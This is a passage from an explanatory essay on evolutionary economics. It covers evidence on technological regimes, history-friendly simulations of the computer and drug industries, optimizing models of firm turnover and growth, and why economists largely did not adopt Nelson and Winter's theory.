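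One manager's answers are an imprecise measure of conditions in an industry, so the true influence of the regime may be larger than these figures suggest. But the evidence for the effects is weaker than the significance tests imply, because the tests treated the 437 units as separate observations even though the index could take at most 73 values, one for each technology in each country surveyed.

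### What the measurements capture

The data on regimes came from managers' ratings, and the data on the pattern they were supposed to explain came from patent records. Using separate sources is a strength, because it meant that nobody classified an industry as entrepreneurial just because newcomers were innovating in it. But most of the managers worked for Europe's 500 largest firms. They may have considered protection effective because their firms already dominated the technology, in which case the pattern influenced the ratings.

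Two of the ratings also fit their definitions poorly. The researchers measured opportunity by the importance of outside sources such as suppliers and universities, which is closer to how accessible knowledge is than to how much a given research budget will yield. They measured cumulativeness by whether frequent improvements deter imitation, which largely reflects how well innovations are protected. The two measures overlapped enough that the researchers put them in separate regressions, and they called their cumulativeness measure very rough.

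The American economist David Audretsch used the idea of regimes to study how new firms fare, a subject he returned to in *Technological Regimes, Industrial Demography and the Evolution of Industrial Structures*. In 1991 he reported on the ten-year survival of about 11,000 American manufacturers founded in 1976. New firms survived better in industries where small firms innovated more. Audretsch counted innovations reported in trade journals, which avoids the problems of patent data. But he identified entrepreneurial regimes by how much small firms innovated, which is close to the pattern a regime is supposed to explain. His results therefore show that the pattern matters for survival, but they don't show what causes the pattern.

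Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation too, because many innovations never receive one and the value of patents varies enormously. A "newcomer" in the European data may be an old company that has just started to patent in a field. Ease of protection is especially hard to test with patents, because firms that find them effective may apply for more. Breschi and colleagues partly answered this by looking at secrecy separately. Where secrecy worked well, patenting was also more concentrated and newcomers had a smaller share. A greater willingness to patent cannot easily explain that, since firms that can rely on secrecy have less need for patents.

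Regimes can also change. Many industries begin with many new firms and later consolidate around a few large ones, until a new technology gives outsiders another chance to enter, as happened in computers. Breschi and colleagues assumed that conditions stayed constant from 1978 to 1991. Over longer periods, the theory risks becoming circular if researchers infer a new regime from the arrival of new innovators. To avoid this, they would have to measure the change in conditions first and then check whether the innovators changed too.

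### What patent races predict

Economists who assume that firms maximize profit have their own explanations of who innovates. Suppose the only bottle maker in a region earns $100 a day, and someone is about to patent a slightly better machine. If the bottle maker gets the patent, it keeps the market and its $100. If a newcomer gets it, the two share the market and earn $40 each. The patent is worth $60 a day to the bottle maker and $40 to the newcomer, so the bottle maker will outbid the newcomer. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this kind of argument in 1982.

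Now suppose the machine is so good that its owner would take the whole market and earn $150 a day, and nobody knows when research will produce it. A newcomer that succeeded would earn $150 a day more than it does now, but the bottle maker would gain only $50, because the new profits would replace the $100 it already earns. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that the established firm may then invest less than its challenger.

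Optimizing models can thus also produce both of Schumpeter's patterns. They usually focus on what each firm stands to gain or lose, while Winter focused on what each firm knows how to do. Levin and Reiss surveyed models of research and market structure and considered Nelson and Winter's the most comprehensive, but noted that nobody could solve them mathematically. Breschi and colleagues drew their predictions from both kinds of theory, citing, for instance, Winter's simulations on cumulativeness and optimizing models by Boyan Jovanovic and Saul Lach on protection. Their results therefore support the claim that technological conditions shape who innovates, but do not show that firms follow routines or satisfice.

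A more decisive test compares how much research established firms do with what they get from it. If incentives are the whole explanation, established firms may spend less on a radical innovation, but that spending should be about as productive as a newcomer's. If their routines fit the old technology, they should get less from the same effort. Rebecca Henderson made this comparison in 1993 for firms that built machines for printing circuit patterns on chips. Established firms invested more than newcomers in small improvements, as Gilbert and Newbery's argument predicts, but their research on radical innovations was significantly less productive than newcomers'.

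An optimizing model can assume that established firms are worse at radical research, but the evolutionary theory gives a reason to expect it. Technological regimes are probably still the evolutionary tradition's best example of a testable result, since the predictions cover many industries and several of the predictions could have failed. But the evidence from many industries fits both theories about equally well, and only evidence from a single industry favors the evolutionary one.

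## Simulating the histories of the computer and pharmaceutical industries

The history of a single industry is harder to simulate than the general patterns that the first evolutionary models aimed to reproduce. Those models generated growing output, and a few large firms among many small ones, with little trouble. Malerba, Nelson and colleagues (2001), in *History-Friendly models*, asked whether reproducing such patterns had been too easy, since very different processes can lead to the same one. By then, Malerba, Nelson, Orsenigo and Winter had begun to build history-friendly models, which simulate the main events in the history of one industry.

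### From an explanation to a program

The modelers begin with a list of events, such as the rise of IBM, and the explanations that historians and other specialists have given for them. An explanation may sound convincing and still have a gap, because it is hard to follow several processes that affect each other over decades. To simulate a historian's claim that loyal customers protected IBM from its rivals, for example, a programmer has to decide how much more likely a customer is to choose a firm with 80 percent of the market than one with 20 percent.

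After turning the explanation into rules, the modelers look for settings that reproduce the events, then change one assumption at a time. If specialists credit IBM's dominance to customer loyalty, a run with much weaker loyalty should produce less dominance. Malerba, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Public Policies and Changing Boundaries of Firms in a "History Friendly" Model*, consider this step essential, so a model that reproduced the history under every setting would fail. The modelers try to match the order and direction of events and do not fit the settings closely to data. In that respect, their standard is less demanding than the one Nelson and Winter used when they calibrated the growth simulation to Solow's figures.

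### Why one firm dominated mainframes

By the mid-1950s IBM had about 85 percent of the American computer market, according to the historian Steven Usselman's *IBM and its Imitators* (1993). It kept its lead in mainframes, the large computers that companies and laboratories bought, even after the microprocessor arrived in the 1970s. New firms used microprocessors to open a market for personal computers. IBM entered that market later and won a substantial share, but never dominated it. Malerba, Nelson, Orsenigo and Winter (1999), in *'History-Friendly' Models of Industry Evolution*, set out to reproduce these events.

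A computer in their model has two characteristics, performance and cheapness, which is 1 divided by the price. Large organizations care mostly about performance, and small users mostly about cheapness. Each group also has minimum requirements and buys nothing that falls short of them. If a computer meets the requirements, its merit to a buyer is

M = b₀ × (cheapness − minimum)^b₁ × (performance − minimum)^b₂

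where b₀, b₁ and b₂ are constants. M is also the number of machines the buyer orders. Computers built from transistors are never cheap enough for small users, so the personal computer market does not exist until microprocessors arrive.

If several computers are good enough, a buyer chooses computer i with probability

c₀ × Mᵢ^c₁ × (mᵢ + d₁)^c₂ × (Aᵢ + d₂)^c₃

where m is the maker's market share and A reflects its advertising. The constants d₁ and d₂ give newcomers a chance, and c₀ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponent c₂ sets the strength of brand loyalty. Suppose an established firm with 80 percent of the market sells a computer with a merit of 10, and its only rival sells one with a merit of 12. Ignore advertising, and let c₁ be 1 and d₁ be 0.1. If c₂ is zero, the established firm wins a given buyer 45 percent of the time. If c₂ is 1, it wins 71 percent of the time, so its market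 share shrinks slowly. If c₂ is 2, it wins 88 percent of the time, and the worse computer gains market share.

Firms improve their computers through research. In each period, performance and cheapness each rise by

a₀ × R^a₁ × T^a₂ × (L − X)^a₃ × e

where R is the firm's research spending on that characteristic, T is how long it has worked with its present technology, X is the level it has reached, L is the highest level the technology allows, and e is a random factor. Firms start with random budgets and a random but permanent balance between performance and cheapness in their research. Those that run out of money before they have a saleable computer fail. The others use 15 percent of their profit to repay their investors and spend fixed fractions of the rest on research and advertising. An early lead tends to grow, because higher sales pay for more research and also attract more buyers.

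The modelers choose the date when microprocessors arrive, and new firms use them first. An established firm is more likely to recognize the threat if its own designs are close to the limit of what transistors allow and if the best microprocessor firm has made a lot of progress. Once it recognizes the threat, it has to pay to switch to microprocessors, and it loses much of the benefit of its experience. When the personal computer market is large enough relative to the mainframe market, the firm can enter it by setting up a new division, as the modelers describe IBM doing. The division receives part of the parent's money and skills, and starts with a personal computer of average quality and a new, randomly chosen balance in its research.

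In the standard run, one firm takes 80 to 90 percent of the mainframe market within a few years and never falls below that. It switches to microprocessors fairly quickly, because its transistor designs are already advanced and it has plenty of money. Its new division wins a substantial share of the personal computer market but does not dominate it. The division arrives after its rivals, and the modelers set brand loyalty much lower in this market. They justified this by noting that many rival machines ran the same software as IBM's, so customers could easily switch to a cheaper brand.

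### Changing one assumption at a time

Malerba and colleagues changed the model's assumptions to see which events would disappear. In *History friendly models* (2019), Capone, Malerba and colleagues later used the same model and varied the number of firms that try to enter at the start.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Weaker brand loyalty in mainframes | Mainframe market much less concentrated |
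| Microprocessors arrive earlier | Mainframe leader wins little of the personal computer market |
| Research spending and advertising count for more, experience for less | Leader's share of personal computers only slightly different |
| The same, plus cheaper entry and more money for the new division | Leader dominates personal computers too |
| Up to 100 early firms instead of 6 | One firm still dominates mainframes, but it is more often a newcomer with microprocessors |

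In the model, weaker brand loyalty alone reduced concentration, but when buyers paid more attention to a computer's merit, a dominant firm still emerged, and the market could become even more concentrated than before. The firm with the best computer attracted most of the buyers and spent its profits on extending its lead. This route to dominance was not part of the historians' explanation.

The modelers also tested a different way of entering the personal computer market, in which the leader relied on its mainframe skills. IBM's way gained market share much faster, but relying on mainframe skills led to a slightly higher share in the end. The mainframe-based strategy did much worse only when the modelers made personal computers more different from mainframes.

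To study antitrust policy, they added an authority that splits a firm with 75 percent of the mainframe market into two halves. The effect depended on how long the authority waited after the firm had reached that share:

- **One year.** The market soon became concentrated again, though somewhat less than in the standard run. Often the authority had split the only firm selling computers.
- **Five years.** The rivals were still small, but the halves were closer to them in size. A new dominant firm took longer to emerge, and concentration stayed lower.
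- **Ten years.** Both halves were already much larger than their rivals. One of them took over, and concentration ended up about as high as without a breakup.
- **Twenty years.** Little technical progress was left to make, so neither half could pull ahead, and the two shared the market.

A breakup after one or five years also made the personal computer market less concentrated, because both halves entered it. But if one half kept all of the old firm's brand loyalty, it quickly regained dominance. The American government sued IBM, but the case ended in 1982 without a breakup, so these are predictions about a policy that was never carried out.

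### Making or buying components

In *Vertical Integration and Dis-integration of Computer Firms*, Malerba, Nelson and colleagues (2008) added component makers to a model of the computer industry to explain why IBM made its own transistors and integrated circuits but bought its microprocessors from Intel. In the model, a computer maker is more likely to start making components if the component technology is mature and the computer maker is large compared with the biggest supplier. It is more likely to stop if the best components on the market are much better than its own.

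On average over 100 simulation runs, the mainframe leader made its own components until microprocessors arrived and then mostly bought them. Microprocessor makers also sold to other industries, and that income paid for research the leader could not match. In runs without those outside customers, or with microprocessors as a smaller advance, the leader went back to making its own components or never stopped. In runs without customer loyalty to component brands, the microprocessor market was less concentrated, but computer makers still bought most of their microprocessors. The shift to buying components therefore did not require a dominant supplier like Intel, although the actual industry had one.

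The model matches the order of events better than their dates. If one period is a quarter of a year, as Malerba and colleagues suggest, microprocessors arrive twenty years after integrated circuits in the model, whereas the actual gap was little more than ten years.

They had already used a version of this model to compare policies. Splitting a firm as soon as it reached 70 percent of the market left concentration unchanged. Open standards, which they represented by removing brand loyalty, greatly reduced concentration. But mainframes then improved more slowly, because no firm was large enough to spend as much on research as the old leader had.

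### Why no firm dominated drugs

No drug company has ever had a market share like IBM's. For much of the twentieth century, drug companies relied on random screening, in which chemists tested thousands of compounds for useful effects. From the 1970s on, molecular biology and genetic engineering gave researchers a better idea of where to look, and scientists founded many small biotechnology companies. Most of these sold or licensed their discoveries to the large drug companies, or worked with them, rather than replacing them.

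Malerba and Orsenigo built a history-friendly model of this industry, which they and others later developed with a focus on random screening. As Capone and colleagues describe the model, firms search blindly among possible drugs, most of which are useless. A firm that finds a promising drug gets a patent, which also covers similar drugs for a limited time. The firm then has to develop the drug, which is expensive and may fail. Each drug serves one submarket, a group of customers with similar needs. Other firms can discover competing drugs, and they can copy the original once its patent expires.

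Discovering one drug does not make a firm better at discovering the next, although the profits pay for more research. A successful drug also does not win customers in other submarkets. If 20 firms each had a monopoly in 5 of 100 equally large submarkets, each would have only 5 percent of the industry.

Concentration also depends on the size of the submarkets. If one submarket accounted for half of all sales, the firm with the only drug for it would have at least half the industry. By the same reasoning, longer patents could raise concentration, because each monopoly would last longer, or lower it, because the extra profits would pay for research that might open up new submarkets.

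Having many submarkets does not guarantee low concentration. Capone and colleagues deliberately started from a version of the model in which research was costly and its results very uncertain, and in that version the industry became fairly concentrated. They then made three changes and compared the results with that starting point:

| Change | Submarkets discovered | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
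| Research subsidies for all firms | 60% more | much lower |
| Better chances for firms with more past discoveries | about 10% more | higher |
| More search in submarkets with more customers | 15% fewer | about the same |

When past discoverers had a better chance of making further discoveries, drug research became more cumulative, like computer research in the other model, and concentration rose. This supports the explanation of why the two industries differ. Biotechnology might have a similar effect if it lets firms build on their earlier discoveries. When firms searched mainly in the largest submarkets, they crowded into those and neglected the rest. The subsidies worked only if firms received them early, while much of the field was still unexplored.

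### How much a reproduced history proves

In 1999 Malerba and his coauthors concluded that the specialists' explanation of the computer industry was consistent and could generate the events it was meant to explain. The simulation establishes this, but not that the explanation is true. A broken-down train could explain why someone was late for work, for example, but the person may have overslept instead.

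One objection is that many different settings could reproduce the same history. The equations for customers alone contain more than a dozen constants, and the modelers had only a handful of events to match. They reply that common sense limits the plausible values, and that the model must fail to reproduce the history when they change the supposed cause. This test shows that brand loyalty matters near the settings they chose, but it can't rule out that a very different combination would also reproduce the history. Their own runs with choosy customers show that a firm can come to dominate mainframes in another way. Measuring brand loyalty directly would help, but Windrum noted that they gave no data on whether it was stronger in mainframes than in personal computers.

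The modelers also knew the events in advance. They can answer that they were testing the logic of an explanation, which did not require new events, and that a sequence of events is harder to fit than a single pattern. But some of the events followed closely from the rules. The leader enters the personal computer market late, by a procedure copied from IBM, and the modelers had made brand loyalty weak there. A fairer test would be minicomputers, medium-sized machines that came on the market in the 1960s. IBM never dominated that market either, and the 1999 model leaves it out. Someone could add it, keep the existing settings, and see whether the leader does as poorly there as IBM did.

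Windrum argued that the computer model left out open-ended search and selection, the two processes that define an evolutionary model. Its firms move toward limits that the modelers fixed beforehand, which in Windrum's view built in the final outcome. The complaint about search is largely right, although the pool of techniques in Nelson and Winter's growth simulation was finite too. The complaint about selection is weaker because, although the model has no replicator equation, better computers win more buyers, profitable firms can spend more on research, and firms without money fail. The limits also do not determine who wins, since changes in brand loyalty or in the number of early firms lead to different outcomes. In the later model with component makers, firms draw new designs at random, as they did in Nelson and Winter's 1982 book.

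Windrum added that history is open to dispute. A modeler who started from the history of Microsoft or Hewlett-Packard would have listed different events. Windrum and the modelers also disagree about whether IBM set up a separate business to enter personal computers. IBM developed its machine in a fairly independent unit in Florida that remained part of the company, so this disagreement may be partly about what "separate" means. Windrum's remedy was to collect many detailed case studies and look for patterns that hold across them.

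Even a perfect match would not show that firms follow routines. Malerba and colleagues acknowledged that a history-friendly model does not have to be evolutionary. They cited Boyan Jovanovic and Glenn MacDonald's 1993 model of an industry's life cycle, from the optimizing tradition, as a possible forerunner. To compare the two theories, someone would have to replace the rule-following firms in the computer model with firms that look ahead, and check whether the model then reproduces the history less well.

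### What a historian found at IBM

Six years before the first history-friendly model, Usselman tested Nelson and Winter's theory on the computer industry without a simulation. He concluded that it explained IBM's success between 1945 and 1965 remarkably well.

Before the Second World War, IBM leased mechanical accounting machines. Its salespeople persuaded customers to use them for new tasks, its engineers maintained them on site, and its factory workers were used to constant design changes. Early computers required much the same work. When the US Air Force ordered 23 pairs of computers for an air defense system, it chose IBM because of the company's experience with assembly and service, although the designer had preferred other firms.

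General Electric and RCA had long made their own electronic components, and a former research director of Bell Labs predicted that such firms would eventually dominate the industry. But both gave up on computers. Usselman suggested they had too little experience selling complex machines to ordinary businesses, but he called this speculative because he knew of no detailed studies of computer production at either firm.

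British Tabulating Machines made IBM's products under license until 1949 and superficially resembled IBM, but it was weaker in production engineering and faced sluggish demand. The Japanese government stimulated demand and protected domestic firms, but let them compete with each other. Domestic firms' share of the Japanese market rose from 18 percent in 1961 to 54 percent in 1966.

This history supports the claim that firms do best when a new task suits what they already do, but the simulation leaves out this advantage. Firms in the computer model start with the same technical abilities and differ only in their budgets, the direction of their research and their luck. The model can therefore explain why one firm came to dominate mainframes, but not why that firm was IBM.

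Usselman's account also suggests that customers may have stayed with IBM because its service was good. The model has no variable for service, so a high exponent on market share could represent good service as easily as brand loyalty. An antitrust authority would need to know which, because customers who stay for the service are free to leave when a rival offers something better.

### Other industries

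In *History-Friendly Modeling* (2021), Capone and Li found 42 articles on the method published by the end of 2020. Some of the models help to choose between rival explanations, which is more useful than reproducing a history with only one in mind. Thomas Brenner and Johann Peter Murmann, for example, simulated the synthetic dye industry before the First World War, when German firms overtook British and French ones. The German firms might have succeeded because of their universities, their existing skills or Germany's late adoption of patents. In the simulation, the strength of the universities and their response to the industry's needs mattered most.

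In computer networking, Cisco's history differed from IBM's. Cisco dominated the market for routers, which direct traffic between networks, and went on to dominate the newer market for switches. Roberto Fontana and Lorenzo Zirulia reproduced this in a model where the leader buys the pioneer of the new market and benefits from customers' reluctance to change suppliers. Under these conditions, a dominant firm may be able to extend its dominance to a new market.

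More recent models deal with the strategies of particular firms. One from 2020 is about why Chrysler was the first to succeed with minivans, and one from 2021 is about how Chinese companies entered the mobile phone industry. Even so, Capone and Li found that researchers in business strategy, many of whom accept Nelson and Winter's theory, have rarely used history-friendly models. They suggested this is partly because these researchers had long been looking for general laws, and a model that stays close to one industry's history may not apply to any other.

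## Why most economists did not adopt the theory

Business scholars cite Nelson and Winter's 1982 book, though they may rarely run simulations in Nelson and Winter's style. From 1983 to 1989, business and management journals cited the book 82 times and economics journals 142 times. From 2006 to 2012, business and management journals cited it 1,766 times and economics journals 515 times.

Economists came to cite the book almost four times as often as before, while business scholars cited it more than twenty times as often. But the three economics journals that cited it most, *Industrial and Corporate Change*, the *Journal of Evolutionary Economics* and the *Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization*, are all outside the discipline's mainstream. Nelson noted that many evolutionary economists work in business schools or science policy programs. Italy and Germany are partial exceptions, because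 evolutionary economists there have kept a stronger position in economics departments.

The people who cite the book do not form a single school either. Among 8,474 articles on evolutionary themes from 1986 to 2010, those that cited it mostly belonged to separate fields, such as organizational learning and business strategy, which seldom drew on each other. No large body of later theory developed from it. *On the divergence of research paths in evolutionary economics*, Sandra Silva and Aurora Teixeira's survey of fifty years of article abstracts, also concluded that evolutionary contributions had apparently not converged.

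Nelson nevertheless believed that many empirical economists think in evolutionary terms, even if they teach the textbook theory. When they write for the public about high-tech competition or the need to finance new firms, they describe a process of trial, error and replacement. He added that the top journals often publish empirical work that reflects this thinking. Bloom and his colleagues' studies of management practices, for example, appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. But optimizing models also imply that new firms continually replace old ones, so an economist can believe this without being an evolutionary economist.

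### Turnover among firms that optimize

In 1982, the year of Nelson and Winter's book, Boyan Jovanovic published *Selection and the Evolution of Industry*. New firms in his model differ in efficiency, but their owners do not know how efficient they are. Suppose half of all new bottle makers are efficient, and that an efficient firm has a good year 70 percent of the time and an inefficient one 30 percent. After two good years, an owner can be 84 percent sure that the firm is efficient, and expands it. After two bad years, the owner can be only 16 percent sure, and may close it. Many firms fail even though every owner acts sensibly. The model also predicts that young firms fail more often than old ones and grow faster if they survive. Economists have since found both patterns in many industries.

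A firm's efficiency never changes in Jovanovic's model, so turnover dies down once firms have learned how good they are. In a 1992 model, Hugo Hopenhayn kept turnover going by letting each firm's productivity z change at random. The value of a firm is

V(z) = profit(z) + β × max(0, expected V(z′))

where z′ is next year's productivity and β is what a dollar next year is worth today. The zero stands for closing, which the owner chooses if staying open would bring an expected loss. New firms enter until the expected value of a newcomer equals the cost of opening.

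Suppose an industry has 60 highly productive firms and 30 less productive ones. Each year, 6 of the 60 fall into the lower group, 6 of the 30 move up, another 6 of the 30 fail, and 6 new firms enter the lower group. The totals are still 60 and 30, so the industry looks stable. A highly productive firm also has a 90 percent chance of remaining so for another year, so productivity gaps last.

Hopenhayn assumed these changes in productivity without explaining them. Richard Ericson and Ariel Pakes (1995) made them depend on what firms invest, which is how two equally rational factories can come to differ in productivity. For example, suppose a bottle maker that spends x million dollars on research has a probability of x / (1 + x) of moving up one step in quality, and that the step is worth G million dollars. The firm maximizes its expected profit by spending √G − 1 million dollars. It spends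 $1 million if the step is worth $4 million, $2 million if the step is worth $9 million, and nothing if the step is worth $1 million or less. The value of a step depends on the quality of rivals' bottles, so each firm also has to anticipate its rivals' research.

### Growth through creative destruction

Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt (1992) extended this kind of reasoning to the growth of a whole economy. The firm with the best product earns a monopoly profit until someone invents a better one. Let π be that yearly profit, r the interest rate, R the research spending of would-be successors, and λ the yearly chance of success that each unit of spending buys. The leading position is then worth

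V = π / (r + λR)

More research makes the leading position less valuable, because the leader will lose it sooner. Investors fund more research until another dollar is expected to return one dollar.

Suppose the leading firm's profit is $10 million a year, the interest rate is 5 percent, and each $1 million of research has a 2 percent chance of success per year. Suppose also that profits and research costs do not grow. Investors spend $7.5 million a year, which makes the yearly rate of innovation 15 percent and the leading position worth $10 million / 0.20 = $50 million. A 2 percent chance of winning $50 million is worth the $1 million it costs. If every innovation raises productivity by 10 percent, productivity grows by about 1.4 percent a year. In the basic model, outsiders do all of this research, because the leader would partly be replacing its own profits.

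*From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the prize committee's popular account, calls Aghion and Howitt's model the first macroeconomic model of creative destruction with general equilibrium, meaning that production, research, finance and household saving all have to fit together. Economists can therefore use it to ask whether a market economy does the right amount of research. It may do too little, because later inventors build on an innovation after its owner has stopped earning from it, or too much, because a firm with a slightly better product can take the leader's entire profit. Nelson and Winter's growth simulation has no households whose welfare economists could use to answer the question. So economists who advise governments on research subsidies had a reason to prefer Aghion and Howitt's model, even if they doubted that real firms optimize.

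Some optimizing models also contain a search process very close to Nelson and Winter's. In *Equilibrium Imitation and Growth* (2014), Jesse Perla and Christopher Tonetti let a firm stop producing for a time to copy a randomly chosen producer. Suppose the producers it might copy have an average productivity of 2.5. A firm with a productivity of 1 would give up one year's output of 1 and could expect to gain 1.5 every year afterward. A firm at 2.4 would give up 2.4 to gain 0.1 a year, so it keeps producing. As in Nelson and Winter's simulation, firms search only when they have fallen far enough behind.

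Nelson and Winter chose their threshold, a 16 percent return, whereas Perla and Tonetti calculated theirs from the costs and benefits of searching. This difference suggests a test. If copying becomes more expensive, an optimizing firm will wait until it is further behind before it searches, but a satisficing firm will search at the same point as before unless its standard for acceptable results has also changed.

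### The facts that both theories explain

Economists who modeled firms as optimizers took longer to explain why most industries have a few very large firms and many small ones. In a 2004 model by Tor Jakob Klette and Samuel Kortum, each product a firm makes gives it another chance to improve on another firm's product and take over that product's market. A firm with ten products is ten times as likely to gain one as a firm with a single product, and ten times as likely to lose one, so a few lucky firms become very large. Nelson and Winter had used a similar mechanism in 1978, making a firm's chances of innovating proportional to its capital.

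| Fact | Evolutionary theory | Dynamic optimizing theory |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in an industry differ | Search is local and partly random | Firms start out different, or have different luck in research |
| Firms keep opening and closing | Newcomers bring new techniques, and unprofitable firms shrink | Owners learn that they are inefficient, or their productivity falls |
| A few firms are very large | Success pays for expansion and more search | Each product brings another chance to gain one |
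| Productivity gaps last | Routines persist and are hard to copy | Productivity changes slowly, or catching up costs too much |
| Productivity grows | Falling returns make firms search | Firms compete for temporary monopolies |

These facts do not favor either theory. But Nelson and Winter's 1982 simulation already combined differences among firms, entry, unequal sizes and growth in one model. Jovanovic's model has no long-run growth, and Aghion and Howitt's basic model has only one leading producer at a time. Klette and Kortum combined these features in 2004. The evolutionary theory was therefore ahead for some time, but economists who waited could eventually explain the same facts without giving up optimization.

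### The 2025 prize

The 2025 economics prize rewarded explanations of innovation-driven growth, the subject evolutionary economists had put at the center of their theory. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025), Aghion and Howitt shared half the prize for their theory of creative destruction. The other half went to the economic historian Joel Mokyr for identifying the conditions for sustained technological progress.

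Mokyr had argued that inventors before the Industrial Revolution often knew that something worked but not why, which made their inventions hard to build on. In his account, growth became continuous when science began to explain why techniques worked and practical experience began to improve the science. His argument is much closer to evolutionary economics than Aghion and Howitt's model is. Nelson had used it in his own work, and in 2008 Mokyr, Hodgson, Knudsen and three others defended applying Darwinian principles to social change.

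Innovation economists at UNU-MERIT (2025), a research institute in Maastricht, welcomed the prize as "belated recognition" of research choices their community had made in the 1980s. They counted Nelson and the British economist Christopher Freeman among its members. The prize recognized their subject, but the model it honored relies on the optimizing firms that Nelson and Winter had rejected. Nelson had died earlier that year, and the Academy does not choose winners who have died, so his absence in 2025 doesn't show what the committee thought of him.

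Economists outside the tradition also disagreed about how much the Nobel winners had achieved. Ufuk Akcigit, in *Creative destruction in economic growth*, argued that the winners' ideas had moved innovation from the periphery to the center of thinking about growth. That is true of mainstream economics, but innovation had been central to Nelson and Winter's work since before 1982. Timothy Taylor, in *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (Conversable Economist, 2025), thought all three winners fully deserved the prize, but that innovation-driven growth was "not yet fully explained."

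RePEc's *Economics Nobel Prizes* lists Robert Hall and Michael Woodford as the 2026 winners, for the microeconomic foundations of policies to stabilize the economy. In Jacobin's *A Nobel Prize for Being Wrong* (2026), Francesco Lamperti and Andrea Roventini, who build agent-based models, objected that the winners' models had encouraged an illusion of stability before the 2008 financial crisis. The older dispute about optimization continues, but it is now more often about recessions than about firms.

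### Winter's explanation

Winter thought economists hardly considered a theory that did not assume rational choice, whatever its other merits. He found this bizarre in an empirical science, because experiments had overwhelmingly refuted rational choice as a description of individual behavior. He compared parts of economic theory to chess, since both are difficult, competitive and absorbing for the players but largely irrelevant to everyone else. But he granted that orthodox economists take self-interest seriously, have convenient tools for working out its consequences, and sometimes reach surprising and valuable conclusions.

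The best support for Winter's claim comes from an opponent, Paul Krugman, who describes himself as "basically a maximization-and-equilibrium kind of guy." He spoke to a group of evolutionary economists in 1996, and Evonomics later republished the talk as *Paul Krugman Is an “Evolution Groupie”*. In Krugman's models of economic geography, firms move to where industry is already concentrated, which attracts still more firms. Other theorists objected that the firms should foresee where industry would end up, but adding this foresight made the models much harder and obscured the point. Krugman also complained that many economists rejected evidence of slow-moving prices on principle, because a rational seller would not behave that way.

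Yet economists have accepted some research that contradicts rational choice. Herbert Simon, whose idea of satisficing Nelson and Winter adopted, won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. Daniel Kahneman won it in 2002 and Richard Thaler in 2017 for work on how people actually decide. Winter called behavioral economics one of several "tolerated heresies" and pointed out that these heresies deal overwhelmingly with individuals, while theorists avoid the inner workings of organizations. This is truer of economic theory than of empirical research, since an economics journal published Bloom's studies. Economists seem willing to accept evidence that some people and firms do not optimize, but not to build their general theory of markets without optimization.

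Winter attributed part of this attitude to Friedman's view that a theory with unrealistic assumptions can still be good if it predicts well. An economist who accepts that view can disregard whatever researchers observe inside firms. Winter noted that physicists were less tolerant when Newton's theory got Mercury's orbit wrong by about a hundredth of a degree per century. Friedman's view helps explain why evidence against maximization had so little effect. But the same view can be used to defend unrealistic assumptions in an evolutionary model, so it doesn't explain why economists preferred optimizing models to evolutionary ones that fit the data about as well.

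### The critics' explanation

Krugman thought evolutionary economists misunderstood biology. They cited the popular writer Stephen Jay Gould but rarely the theorists biologists most admired, so they expected evolution to offer an alternative to maximization and equilibrium. But biologists usually assume that evolution has already run its course and that each animal does the best it can, given what the others do. Krugman's example was a paper by William Hamilton about frogs around a pond, where a snake will eat whichever frog is nearest. A frog is safer in a larger group, so the frogs end up in one cluster. Krugman praised Hamilton for going straight to that result without tracing how the instinct to cluster evolved.

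Collins (2013), in *Why isn't economics evolutionary?*, largely agreed about biology but pointed out that Hamilton had used a simulation to make his point about the frogs. Collins also noted that biologists can often assume a trait has had plenty of time to evolve, but economists usually care about shorter periods. This is a good reply because wages and technologies may change again long before slow market selection has finished.

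Krugman also objected that economists learn little from running many simulations unless someone can build a simpler "model of the model" to explain the results. Evolutionary models are hard to analyze, but this cannot fully explain their reception. Economists also need computers to solve most versions of Ericson and Pakes's model, which has 3.2 million possible situations when five firms can each be at any of 20 levels of quality. Conlisk solved his evolutionary growth model without a computer, but most economists still did not adopt the approach.

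Free parameters are a more serious problem. Optimizing models have them too, but an evolutionary modeler also chooses the firms' decision rules. Suppose the government pays half the research costs of the bottle maker for whom a step in quality is worth $4 million. The optimizing model predicts that its research will rise from $1 million to about $1.8 million. Under a rule such as "spend 5 percent of sales," its research does not change immediately, and a modeler who expects a change has to decide how the subsidy will change the rule. Robert Lucas made a similar point in 1976, when he warned that rules estimated under one policy may fail under another.

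Economists know in advance what the optimizing theory predicts and can compare that with what firms do. The prediction may be wrong, because a firm with a fixed research budget may ignore the subsidy. An evolutionary economist could answer this criticism by measuring firms' rules before a policy changes and using those rules to predict the response.

### Problems within the tradition

Evolutionary economists also had trouble agreeing on what their theory was. In *On evolutionary technological change and economic growth*, Silva (2004) tried to list the assumptions that define it, such as that firms differ and never have full information. But some models that everyone regarded as evolutionary did not fit, because they had no explicit decision rules. Silva instead drew a family tree with six branches, and an economist who wanted to adopt the theory would first have had to choose one of them.

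In a lecture to fellow Schumpeterians, published as *Where Are We Now on an Evolutionary Theory of Economic Growth* (2005), Nelson warned that the growth models were running into "sharply diminishing returns." He thought too many researchers had stayed close to his early work with Winter. That work played down conscious problem-solving and science, paid little attention to how business practices and institutions evolve, and treated growth as a single national total even though whole industries were rising and declining. Economists could object to these weaknesses without being committed to rational choice.

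Business schools offered a larger and friendlier audience. The number of graduate degrees in business awarded by American universities tripled between 1980 and 2009, while the number in social sciences and history rose by about half. A theory in which firms differ is useful to students of strategy. Winter also thought management scholars shared his frustration with economists' neglect of organizations.

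Business citations of the book caught up with economics citations in 1990 and then grew much faster, in the same decade that the main optimizing models spread. This timing does not show whether business schools drew evolutionary economists away or took them in after economics had lost interest. Economists in Italy and Germany could also read Aghion and Howitt, yet evolutionary economics kept a stronger place in their departments, so better rival models cannot be the whole explanation. Where universities offered jobs probably mattered too, though national traditions in economics may have played a part.

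In *The future of evolutionary economics* (2014), Winter described two possible futures for the field. Its members could keep working mainly on technology, business behavior and institutions, or move beyond these areas and challenge mainstream economics more broadly. He did not predict which would happen. In *The Future of Evolutionary Economics Is in a Vision from the Past* (2014), J. W. Stoelhorst agreed that the field was fragmented and had done little to change the mainstream, but questioned whether changing it should be the main goal. He suggested that evolutionary economists would have more influence as part of a wider evolutionary social science. They would still have to build most of those connections, because researchers who cited Nelson and Winter between 1986 and 2010 rarely drew on evolutionary work in anthropology or psychology.

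## Whether AI weights, specifications and training recipes are routines

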